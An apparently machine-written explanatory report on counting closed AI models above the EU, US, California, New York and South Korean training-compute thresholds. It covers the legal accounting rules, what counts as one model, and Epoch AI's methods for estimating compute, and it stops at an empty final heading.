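# Counting closed AI models above regulatory compute thresholds from outside estimates

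## The legal thresholds and why outsiders have to estimate

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A model like the ones behind ChatGPT is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts gradually over trillions of fragments of text. Each fragment takes a few operations per parameter, so the total grows with the size of the model and the amount of text. Because the totals are so large, people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25 FLOP (also written 1e25), which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

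The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of training compute estimates, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP to train. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip in the years just after, performs roughly 4e14 useful operations per second in a large training run, so reaching that total would take about 1,600 years on one H100 or about two months on ten thousand.

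Governments began attaching legal duties to training compute in 2023. Compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, but a developer can work it out before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Most leading companies don't publish the figure, so outsiders have to estimate how many models exceed a legal threshold.

### The EU line at 10^25

The European Union has the lowest of the main thresholds. The EU AI Act regulates the broad class of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. According to a briefing by the law firm BCLP, *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), the European Commission's guidelines start this class at 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion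 parameters on a lot of data.

That class includes a smaller one, general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose developers (the Act calls them providers) have stricter duties. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the rule, sets out two ways for a model to qualify. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes of any model whose cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The second is a decision by the Commission, which can add a model, whatever its compute, if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. A provider whose model is above the threshold may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the provider must prove this.

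The European Commission said in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that it chose the threshold to capture the most advanced models, which at that time came from a handful of companies. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute was already twice the threshold.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which took effect on 27 July according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and made many other changes, but it did not change Articles 51 and 52, which contain the threshold and its procedure, so the threshold stayed at 10^25. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no amendments between Article 50(7) and Article 56(6), and the Commission's consolidated version marks none there either. The closest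 related change is a rewritten Article 97, which still lets the Commission move the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

A provider whose model has systemic-risk status takes on four further duties, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and document the tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole Union;
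- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These duties add to those of every general-purpose provider, which must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies building on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two, but under the European Commission's *Article 53* they lose that exemption if the model has systemic-risk status.

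The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). It gained the power to enforce the rules only on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions on Article 55. So by late August the AI Office had some idea who those providers were, whether from their own notifications or from other sources. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines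 for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

### The lines at 10^26

Elsewhere the usual figure is ten times higher. Two of the rules that used it are now history.

| Rule | Compute line | Further tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | None, but the provider may rebut | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations | Lower line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked January 2025 |
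| US AI diffusion rule (2025) | 10^26 operations | Closed models only | Withdrawal announced May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Signed December 2025, effective date January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act decree | 10^26 FLOP or more | Most advanced technology and serious potential impact | In force since January 2026, with a grace period on fines |

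President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold. It required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model above that threshold, to share their safety test results, and to describe how they protected the model's weights. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the federal reporting requirement.

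The AI diffusion export rule, which the Commerce Department issued in the last days of the Biden administration, used the same number for a different purpose. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast of how many models will exceed such thresholds, describes 10^26 FLOP as the mark of a "controlled model" under the rule. The rule required a licence to send the weights of a closed model above that threshold to most countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind it and told its officials not to enforce it.

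California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has the most detailed public text of the 10^26 rules. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a broadly trained model adaptable to many tasks) trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The EU's article does not mention integer operations. California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes to an earlier model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started training with the intention of using that much compute, which can be well before outsiders have a finished model to examine.

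A developer's obligations then depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A "large" frontier developer, one whose gross revenue together with its affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million; a California State Assembly committee analysis lists the increase among the changes made to address opponents'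 concerns. Who counts as an affiliate may be arguable. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, suggests that the term could include major investors.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the act's definitions. The department must consider, among other factors, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

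New York's RAISE Act originally used the cost of the training run, rather than revenue, as its second test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely, and those amendments added the $500 million revenue test. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's ordinary one.

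South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Operators of systems above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, run a risk-management system, and submit the results to the science ministry. These duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and is capable of broad and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights. An outsider could estimate the training compute, but the other conditions require an official's judgement.

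A model trained with 5e25 FLOP is therefore presumed to be a systemic-risk model in the EU but has no special status in California, New York or South Korea, so "above the threshold" is ambiguous unless the threshold is specified.

### Exceeding the number, falling under the law, and admitting it

Public counts of "regulated models" tend to conflate whether a model's training compute exceeds the legal threshold, whether the law covers the model, and whether the developer has acknowledged either.

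Whether a model exceeds the compute threshold is a matter of arithmetic, even if only a few engineers know the answer. It is the only one of the three questions that a compute estimate addresses directly.

Coverage also depends on facts unrelated to compute. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, the EU rules apply to providers who place models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A laboratory could therefore train a model far above 10^25 FLOP and have no obligations under Article 55 while the model remained experimental. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the rules can still apply to a model that a company uses for internal processes essential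 to a product or service for others. In California, by contrast, a company's status follows from training the model, and a large developer's framework must address the risks of internal use.

Sometimes it is hard to find out even whether a model is on the EU market. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that Brussels could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported, citing the German news site heise, that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU. A count based on compute will also miss any model below 10^25 that the Commission has designated, even though designation makes it fully a systemic-risk model.

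Acknowledgement is the hardest of the three to determine. A provider must notify the Commission when its model meets the condition, but it doesn't have to tell the public at the same time. The European Commission's *Article 52* does require the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, subject to trade secret protection. A model's presence on that list would show that the law covers it, but would not by itself show that it had exceeded 10^25 FLOP, because models can also be listed by designation.

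California's transparency report is an even weaker signal that a model is over the threshold. The report must include the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to make contact. It does not have to include training compute. A developer may also fold the report into a system card, the long safety document that the large laboratories were already publishing before the law existed. A reader therefore often cannot tell whether a company wrote a new system card because its model is over 10^26 or because it always writes one.

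### Why developers stopped publishing the figure

For a decade, developers normally published a model's training compute or enough detail to calculate it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed the training compute in a table, at about 3.1e23 FLOP. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM gave enough detail to calculate about 2.5e24. In March 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and data from its technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Two months later, Google withheld the size of PaLM 2. Developers of the leading closed models have usually not disclosed training compute since then. The companies that still do are mostly those that release their models' weights, such as Meta, which in 2024 reported 3.8e25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

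The competitive reason is that rivals can use a compute figure to estimate fairly well what the model cost and, if they also know its size, roughly how much data went into it. The safety reason is harder to assess from outside, because nobody could learn how to build the model from the compute total alone. Fear of regulation cannot have started the trend, since the GPT-4 report came out seven months before the American executive order and more than a year before the AI Act became law, but it may well help to keep the trend going. A company that now publishes a figure of 1.2e25 FLOP for a model on the EU market publicly concedes the legal presumption, which it could leave open by publishing nothing.

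The new laws do not make training compute public. The technical documentation that providers must keep under Article 53 includes the computational resources used in training, but the AI Office receives it on request and must keep it confidential. California's legislators found in SB 53 that voluntary reporting by developers was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public. They made reporting mandatory but left compute out of what the public gets to see. A regulator may therefore have the exact figure for a model while everyone else has to estimate it from chip counts, training times and test scores.

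## What counts as one model, and which computation is added up

The number of models above a compute threshold depends on whether a chat version and a coding version of the same base model count as two models or one, and on which computation is included in a model's total. Whoever is counting has to fix both rules beforehand.

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP depends on which training runs are added up and which versions count as separate models. Suppose a company trains a base model with 8e24 FLOP, then runs two separate rounds of further training on it, each of 3e24, to make a chat version and a coding version. Counting only the first run gives no models above the threshold. Including the further training gives two models, at 1.1e25 each, if the versions count as separate, and one if everything built from the same base counts as a single model.

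Developers first train a model in a long run on a very large body of data, which they call pre-training. All later training is post-training, including fine-tuning on smaller sets of chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good scores.

### What the Commission adds up

The most detailed accounting rules are in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

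The annex defines training compute differently for each threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, where the class of general-purpose models starts, a provider counts only the computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, a provider counts, as a general rule, all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

| Computation | Part of the total for the 10^25 line? |
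|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and any other training that updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including what the developer throws away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training earlier weights that the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
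| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that help only through what people learn from them | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

The annex does not name reinforcement learning, although it has become one of the largest items in the total. The parameter updates clearly count. The attempts the model generates during training are, on a plain reading, private synthetic data, so generating them should count too, including the failed ones. Training a separate reward model to score the attempts does not count. Neither list mentions running the trained reward model, though the general rule seems to cover it.

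Under the synthetic data rule, generating data can add more compute to the count than training on it. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills in its database, gives the usual approximations of about two operations per parameter to pass one token (a word or part of a word) through a model and about six to train on that token. In the Commission's own example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count all 100. If the generating model is the same size as the one in training, each token kept takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate and about six to train on. Generating the data then takes more than three times as much compute as training on it, unless the developer goes over the same data several times.

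Distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", shows how much two totals for the same model can differ. Suppose a student with 20 billion parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens generated by a teacher with 200 billion parameters. Training the student takes 1.2e24 FLOP and generating the text takes another 4e24, so the total is 5.2e24, which is below the EU threshold. If the developer kept only one token in three, generating the text would take 1.2e25, which alone puts the student above the threshold. The teacher's own training, which might have taken 1e26, is not counted in either case. An outside estimate based only on the student's size and the amount of training data would be 1.2e24, which is too low by a factor of eleven in the second case.

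A developer that merges two separately trained models of 6e24 FLOP each by averaging their weights has to count both totals, or 1.2e25 FLOP, although the averaging itself takes almost no computation. An old model's training compute also counts toward a new model that starts from its weights. But a teacher model's compute doesn't count toward a model that learned from it, even where the teacher contributed more to what that model can do. Teachers are probably left out because models now produce so much of the text on the public internet that nobody could trace every teacher.

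The exclusion for experiments covers a lot of compute. Epoch AI concluded from media reports, in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. The legal total is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a company used to develop a model, though it is a fair guide to how much went into the model itself. The provider also initially decides what counts as an experiment and what counts as a contribution to the model. Compute used to generate synthetic data in a failed trial is excluded if the provider discards the results, but compute used to generate rejected samples in a successful trial is counted.

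California's definition does not mention synthetic data, so a model could have a higher total in Brussels than in Sacramento.

### What Epoch AI adds up

Epoch AI's accounting is simpler because it was meant for studying trends across thousands of models, not for deciding legal cases. Its estimation guide describes the training compute field as total training compute, including pre-training and any pretrained base models used as components, with fine-tuning compute in a separate column. This could be read as excluding fine-tuning from the total, but the field definitions for the same database clearly include it, describing the total as "pretrain + finetune".

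For most of the database's history, it hardly mattered whether the total included post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. A 1% difference is negligible in estimates that are uncertain by a factor of three or more. But if post-training takes as much compute as pre-training, leaving it out halves the total.

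The separate column for fine-tuning compute is also mostly empty. According to the field definitions, 260 of 3,731 models have a figure in that column, while 709 have a named base model. At least 449 derived models therefore have no recorded fine-tuning compute.

The two sets of rules agree on several other points. Both count every operation equally, whatever the numerical precision of the hardware. Epoch AI's GPT-5 article restricts "training compute" to the final training run, which leaves out experiments, as the Commission does. The main gap is synthetic data. The estimation guide has no rule for it, and the GPT-5 article leaves open whether a small model's total should include the training of a larger model that wrote some of its data. In the EU, the Commission counts the compute used to generate the data, if the data is private, but not the compute used to train the larger model.

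An outside estimate near the threshold may therefore differ from the provider's own even if both rest on correct facts. The 30% margin of error that the Commission allows providers in their estimates could add to the difference.

### One model for life

The Commission defines a model broadly. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, and everything the provider later does to it, or has someone else do on its behalf, belongs to the same model, whether before or after release. The Commission reasons that developers now distil, merge and compress models so freely that it would be hard to draw a boundary between versions.

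This lowers the number of models and raises their compute totals. A base model that starts at 7 × 10^24 FLOP can cross 10^25 FLOP a year after release through post-training alone, without legally becoming a new model. Under the guidelines, providers whose first estimate is below the threshold should therefore keep tracking the total throughout the model's life.

The rules don't settle how to count two branches of the same base model. Suppose the base took 7e24 FLOP to train and each branch had another 2e24 FLOP of its own post-training. Each branch totals 9e24 FLOP including the base, and the two together total 1.1e25 FLOP. The lifecycle rule treats them as one model, which supports the higher total. But the annex counts only computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, and training one branch contributed nothing to the other, so a provider could also defend the lower total.

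### The one-third rule

Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. Thousands of firms fine-tune models they did not build, and the Commission did not want each of them to take on a provider's duties. The modifying company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modification passes that threshold and the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and the company has to notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties.

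The test is relative because compute grows with both the size of a model and the amount of data. Training on a given set of documents takes ten times as much compute for a model ten times larger, so a fixed limit would have covered modest changes to large models and missed drastic changes to small ones.

A modifier may not know how much compute the original model took to train, because many developers keep it secret. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3e24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3e22 if it isn't. This limit can be far lower than a third of the original's actual compute. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6e26 FLOP, a third of which is about 1.5e26. A modifier without an estimate would reach the substitute limit with one forty-sixth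 of that. An outside estimate could therefore have a legal effect, because a modifier that can point to a credible public figure no longer counts as one that "cannot estimate" the original's compute. The guidelines don't discuss whether a third party's estimate would be good enough.

Applied simply, the EU's one-third rule can also leave nobody responsible for a model that crosses the compute threshold through modification. If a company adds 2e24 FLOP to another firm's model of 9e24, the total of 1.1e25 is over the threshold. The addition is only 22% of the original compute, so the modifier does not become a provider under the test, and the original provider did not do the training that took the model over. The Commission could still act, because it calls the one-third figure indicative and promises case-by-case assessment.

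In July 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications would use as much as a third of the original model's training compute, but at least one has since done so. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that the coding software company Cursor disclosed using more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. If Cursor did not build the base, the modification was more than three times the limit. Whether Composer 1.5 would then be a systemic-risk model depends on the base, and on whether the compute for the base and the modification together exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

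### Epoch AI's unit, and its own list

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts models that involve a distinct training run above the threshold, and does not count post-trained versions separately. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training an earlier model, V3, so the two count as one model. GPT-4o also counts once. Epoch AI defends this rule by arguing that post-trained variants are numerous and hard to track, but concedes that some matter in their own right and that a regulator might count each one.

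This comes close to the EU's lifecycle rule, but in a note to its forecast, published two months before the final guidelines, Epoch AI took the one-third test to be the EU's way of telling any two models apart. In the final text, that test applies only to companies other than the model's original developer. Under the lifecycle rule, OpenAI could use twice as much compute to post-train a model as it used to pre-train it, and the result would still count as the same model.

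Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 applies the unit rule unevenly. Epoch AI says it does not separately count different releases built on the same model, such as the many variants of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Yet GPT-4o, o1 and o3 each have an entry. o1 and o3 are OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI gives no figure for either, but includes them because they were probably built on a frontier model at least as capable as GPT-4o and because OpenAI had enough hardware.

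The three entries contradict the rule if their base was GPT-4o itself, but "at least as capable as GPT-4o" could also describe a different base. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article for the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If that is right, the three entries describe one training run, and applying Epoch AI's rule strictly would shorten the list from 33 to 31.

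Part of the explanation may be that the list draws on a database with a looser rule. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which sets out the database's entry criteria, gives priority to the version with the most compute where there are many related models, but allows others that are notable in their own right, as the first widely used reasoning model plainly was. This rule suits a history of AI, but anyone who takes a count from the database has to remove the duplicates first. For closed models this often can't be done with confidence, because developers seldom announce whether a release began with a new pre-training run. The list has separate entries for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the version numbers don't show whether each model had its own run.

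### The GPT-5 case

Both rules are hard to apply to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had taken roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. In its article on the model, Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

Before new reasoning techniques appeared around September 2024, a developer might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates, from limited data, that with these techniques the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance on top of only $20 million of pre-training. The obvious next step was to spend much more on post-training, but this is slower and more expensive with larger models, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI thinks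 OpenAI therefore scaled post-training as far as it could on a model smaller than GPT-4.5.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far reasoning post-training had grown. The article cites one estimate that it could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that uses 1% as much computation as pre-training would catch up in eight months, and an outsider who misjudges the timing by half a year would misjudge that percentage by a factor of more than ten.

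The article gives no total for GPT-5. Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates that the model's reinforcement learning used between 10% and 200% as much compute as its pre-training, with a median estimate of 5e25 FLOP for the total. If reinforcement learning used half as much compute as pre-training, that total implies about 3.3e25 FLOP for pre-training. The table below shows the effect of varying this share, with pre-training compute held at 3.3e25 FLOP in the middle column and the total held fixed in the right-hand column.

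| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training | Total, if pre-training took 3.3e25 | Pre-training, if the total was 5e25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7e25 | 4.5e25 |
| 50% | 5.0e25 | 3.3e25 |
| 100% | 6.7e25 | 2.5e25 |
| 200% | 1.0e26 | 1.7e25 |

GPT-5 is above the EU's 10^25 threshold in every row, even if only pre-training is counted. Its total reaches the 10^26 threshold used in California and elsewhere when the reinforcement learning share is at the top of its range, and a slightly larger pre-training run would put it over. For example, if GPT-4o was the base and Epoch AI's low-precision estimate of 3.8e25 for that model is right, reinforcement learning at 200% of pre-training compute gives a total of about 1.1e26.

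That upper end is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's other figures. Epoch lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25. If GPT-5 used less compute than that in total, and its pre-training used 3.3e25, then its reinforcement learning used less than about 95% as much compute as its pre-training. Either the top half of the range is unlikely, or the figure for GPT-4.5 is too low.

The share would not be easy to work out from chip counts either. Epoch AI assumes in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, where much of the time goes to generating attempts. At the midpoints of those ranges, a company that divided its chip time equally between the two would do half as many operations in reinforcement learning as in pre-training.

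If Kourabi and Patel are right that GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 share a base model, the four products count as one model under the Commission's lifecycle rule. This could also affect the compliance deadline. The EU gives providers longer to comply for models released before 2 August 2025. GPT-5 came out a few days after that date, but GPT-4o had already been on sale for more than a year. OpenAI therefore seems to have an argument that GPT-5 is a later stage of an old model and has the longer deadline.

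### Models that stay inside the company

Some models above the threshold are never released as products. The EU rules can still apply to them if a company needs them internally to provide a product or service, and the Commission's guidelines also include internal uses that affect the rights of people in the Union. A model that a company uses only to screen job applicants in Europe could therefore legally count as being on the market, even if no customer ever uses it.

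It is harder to say whether a large teacher model counts as being on the market when a company keeps it in-house to write training data for a smaller model that it sells. The teacher is arguably essential to the product, since the smaller model would not exist in its present form without it, but its work was arguably finished before the product went on sale. The annex leaves the teacher's training out of the smaller model's total, so the EU counts that training only if the teacher is on the market in its own right. If it is not, a training run of 1e26 FLOP could shape a product used daily across Europe, and only the computation used to write the data would count toward any model's legal total.

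Public trackers can't fill this gap. Epoch AI requires reliable documentation that a model exists before adding it to its database, and its forecast excludes undisclosed models. An announcement is enough documentation, so Llama 4 Behemoth is on the list of 33 at 5.2e25 FLOP, although Meta was still training it when Epoch AI made the entry. The forecast assumes that the largest models of any period will probably be publicly known and that hidden ones will tend to be small. That is reasonable if companies sell their biggest models, but if a company keeps its biggest model private and uses it to train the smaller ones it sells, the hidden model is the largest.

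## How trackers find candidate models and estimate their compute

To build its list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI first searched for models that might be large enough, then estimated the training compute of each one from whatever information was public. The list dates from mid-2025, so it lacks later models such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI now names Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

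### Finding the candidates

At the time, a training run of this size typically occupied thousands of chips for months, and few companies had that many. Epoch AI therefore started with seven developers it knew had enough (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance) and reviewed all their recent releases. It checked other organisations in its database only briefly. Anthropic was not among the seven, though five of its models ended up on the list.

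Epoch AI then searched leaderboards, which rank models by test score. It started with three models that it considered to be above 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Any model that matched or beat the lowest score among the three became a candidate. The tests included MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Epoch AI also checked HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

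For Chinese developers, Epoch AI used two leaderboards that focus on China, CompassRank and CompassArena, and set a lower cut-off. A model on these leaderboards only had to outscore models known to be just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Yi Lightning and Llama 3 70B. A lower cut-off produces more false alarms but is less likely to miss a model over the threshold. Finally, the staff checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models.

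Searching by score can miss models that the legal thresholds cover, because the thresholds are based on training compute, not performance. A developer that used 2e25 FLOP inefficiently could produce a model that scores below the search's cut-off. Leaderboards also can't rank a model that nobody outside the company can use. Saudi Aramco's Metabrain AI, for example, is on the list at 1.1e25 FLOP, although the company had not released it. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database with notes on each estimate, bases that entry on a trade-press article that reported 250 billion parameters and "seven trillion data points" of training data.

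Finding a model like that requires searching the news. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes how Epoch AI first did this for the much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI searched the web in 15 languages besides English and read the top 100 results for several AI keywords in each. The Chinese searches were among the most productive, and searching Baidu for terms such as "trillion parameter" turned up many models that Epoch AI hadn't known about. Epoch AI now runs an automated search every week and expects to add major models within two weeks of release.

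Any such search will miss some models. Rahman and colleagues point to commercial products, such as the cybersecurity suite Darktrace, whose makers publish no technical details, and to branded chatbots that may run on another company's model. At 10^25 FLOP, unannounced models are a bigger gap than these products, because few makers of business software could pay for a training run of that size.

Image and video generators have no standard tests, so Epoch AI assessed them separately, going through the leading services one by one and comparing users' preferences and the developers' resources. It also looked for models above 10^25 FLOP in audio, biology and game-playing, and found none.

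The search left 33 models that Epoch AI believes are above the threshold. It believes another 22 are below but can't rule out that they exceed it. A copy of the database hosted by DataHub has separate fields for models "estimated over 1e25 FLOP" and models that are "maybe" over.

### Counting operations

The best evidence is a figure from the developer. Inflection AI provided one for Inflection-2, which it said it had trained on 5,000 H100 chips for about 10^25 FLOP. Where there is no such figure, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations, which requires the model's size and the amount of training data:

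training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition, run the token through the model, and about four work backwards to calculate how each parameter should change. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, its tokens are counted again on each pass.

Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

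6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 = 3.8e25 FLOP

This agrees with the total that Meta itself reported.

The formula should count only the active parameters of "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The active parameters give about 3.3e24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Using the full parameter count would give 6.0e25 FLOP and wrongly place the model far above it.

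For closed models, the parameter count, the token count, or both are usually guesses. Epoch AI lists ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5e25 FLOP, based on 500 billion parameters and 8.35 trillion tokens. According to the notes in *Compute-intensive models*, the parameter count comes from a post on Xueqiu, a Chinese social network for investors, which described models of 500 billion and 800 billion parameters as still in training. The token count comes from a claim that ByteDance had about 500 terabytes of text and used a tenth of it, which Epoch AI converted into tokens with a rule of thumb.

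The compute estimate for GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is 1.2e25 FLOP, based on ten trillion training tokens and 200 billion parameters. Zhipu's paper reports the token count, but the parameter count is third-party speculation for which Epoch AI found no source. The model would fall below the threshold if it had fewer than about 167 billion parameters.

### Chips, time and utilisation

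Training compute also equals the work that the chips did:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical top speed that goes into training the model. Epoch AI estimates that it is typically 30% to 50% for large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, mainly because developers seldom publish their utilisation.

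GPT-4 is the best-known estimate of this kind. In July 2023, Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, announced that they had gathered details of the model's training from many sources. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page that collects unofficial details of this sort, gives about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12e14 FLOP per second at the usual 16-bit precision. With the midpoints of the ranges, the sum is:

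25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 3.12e14 × 0.34 = 2.2e25 FLOP

Epoch AI's point estimate is 2.1e25 FLOP. The low ends of both ranges give 1.9e25 and the high ends give 2.4e25. This narrow spread understates the uncertainty. OpenAI has not confirmed any of the inputs, and Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 8.2e24 to 4.4e25.

The two formulas can give different results even with good inputs. For Llama 3.1 70B, Meta published the model's size, the approximate amount of data and the total chip time, so Epoch AI could use both methods. Counting operations gives 6.3e24 FLOP. Multiplying 7 million H100-hours by the chip's peak speed and an assumed 40% utilisation gives about 1.0e25, which is 1.6 times as much. The two estimates would match if the chips had run at 25% of peak. Epoch AI recorded the geometric mean, 7.9e24.

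Epoch AI based its estimates for xAI's models on hardware and public statements. xAI trained Grok-3 on a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said that it had used around 15 times as much compute as Grok-2, which had used more than GPT-4. From this and the training time, Epoch AI derived 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok-3 and 3.0e25 FLOP for Grok-2. It had even less information about Grok-1.5, an intermediate model, so it used the geometric mean of the estimates for Grok-1 and Grok-2, 9.3e24 FLOP.

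Several other entries depend on the estimate for GPT-4. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's training compute, which comes to 8.4e24 FLOP under that estimate, just below the threshold. Epoch AI raised the figure to 1.0e25 because it assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, which it outperformed. If GPT-4 actually used 3e25 FLOP, the 40% figure would put Inflection-2.5 at 1.2e25, above the threshold without Epoch AI's assumption.

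### Working back from a stated cost

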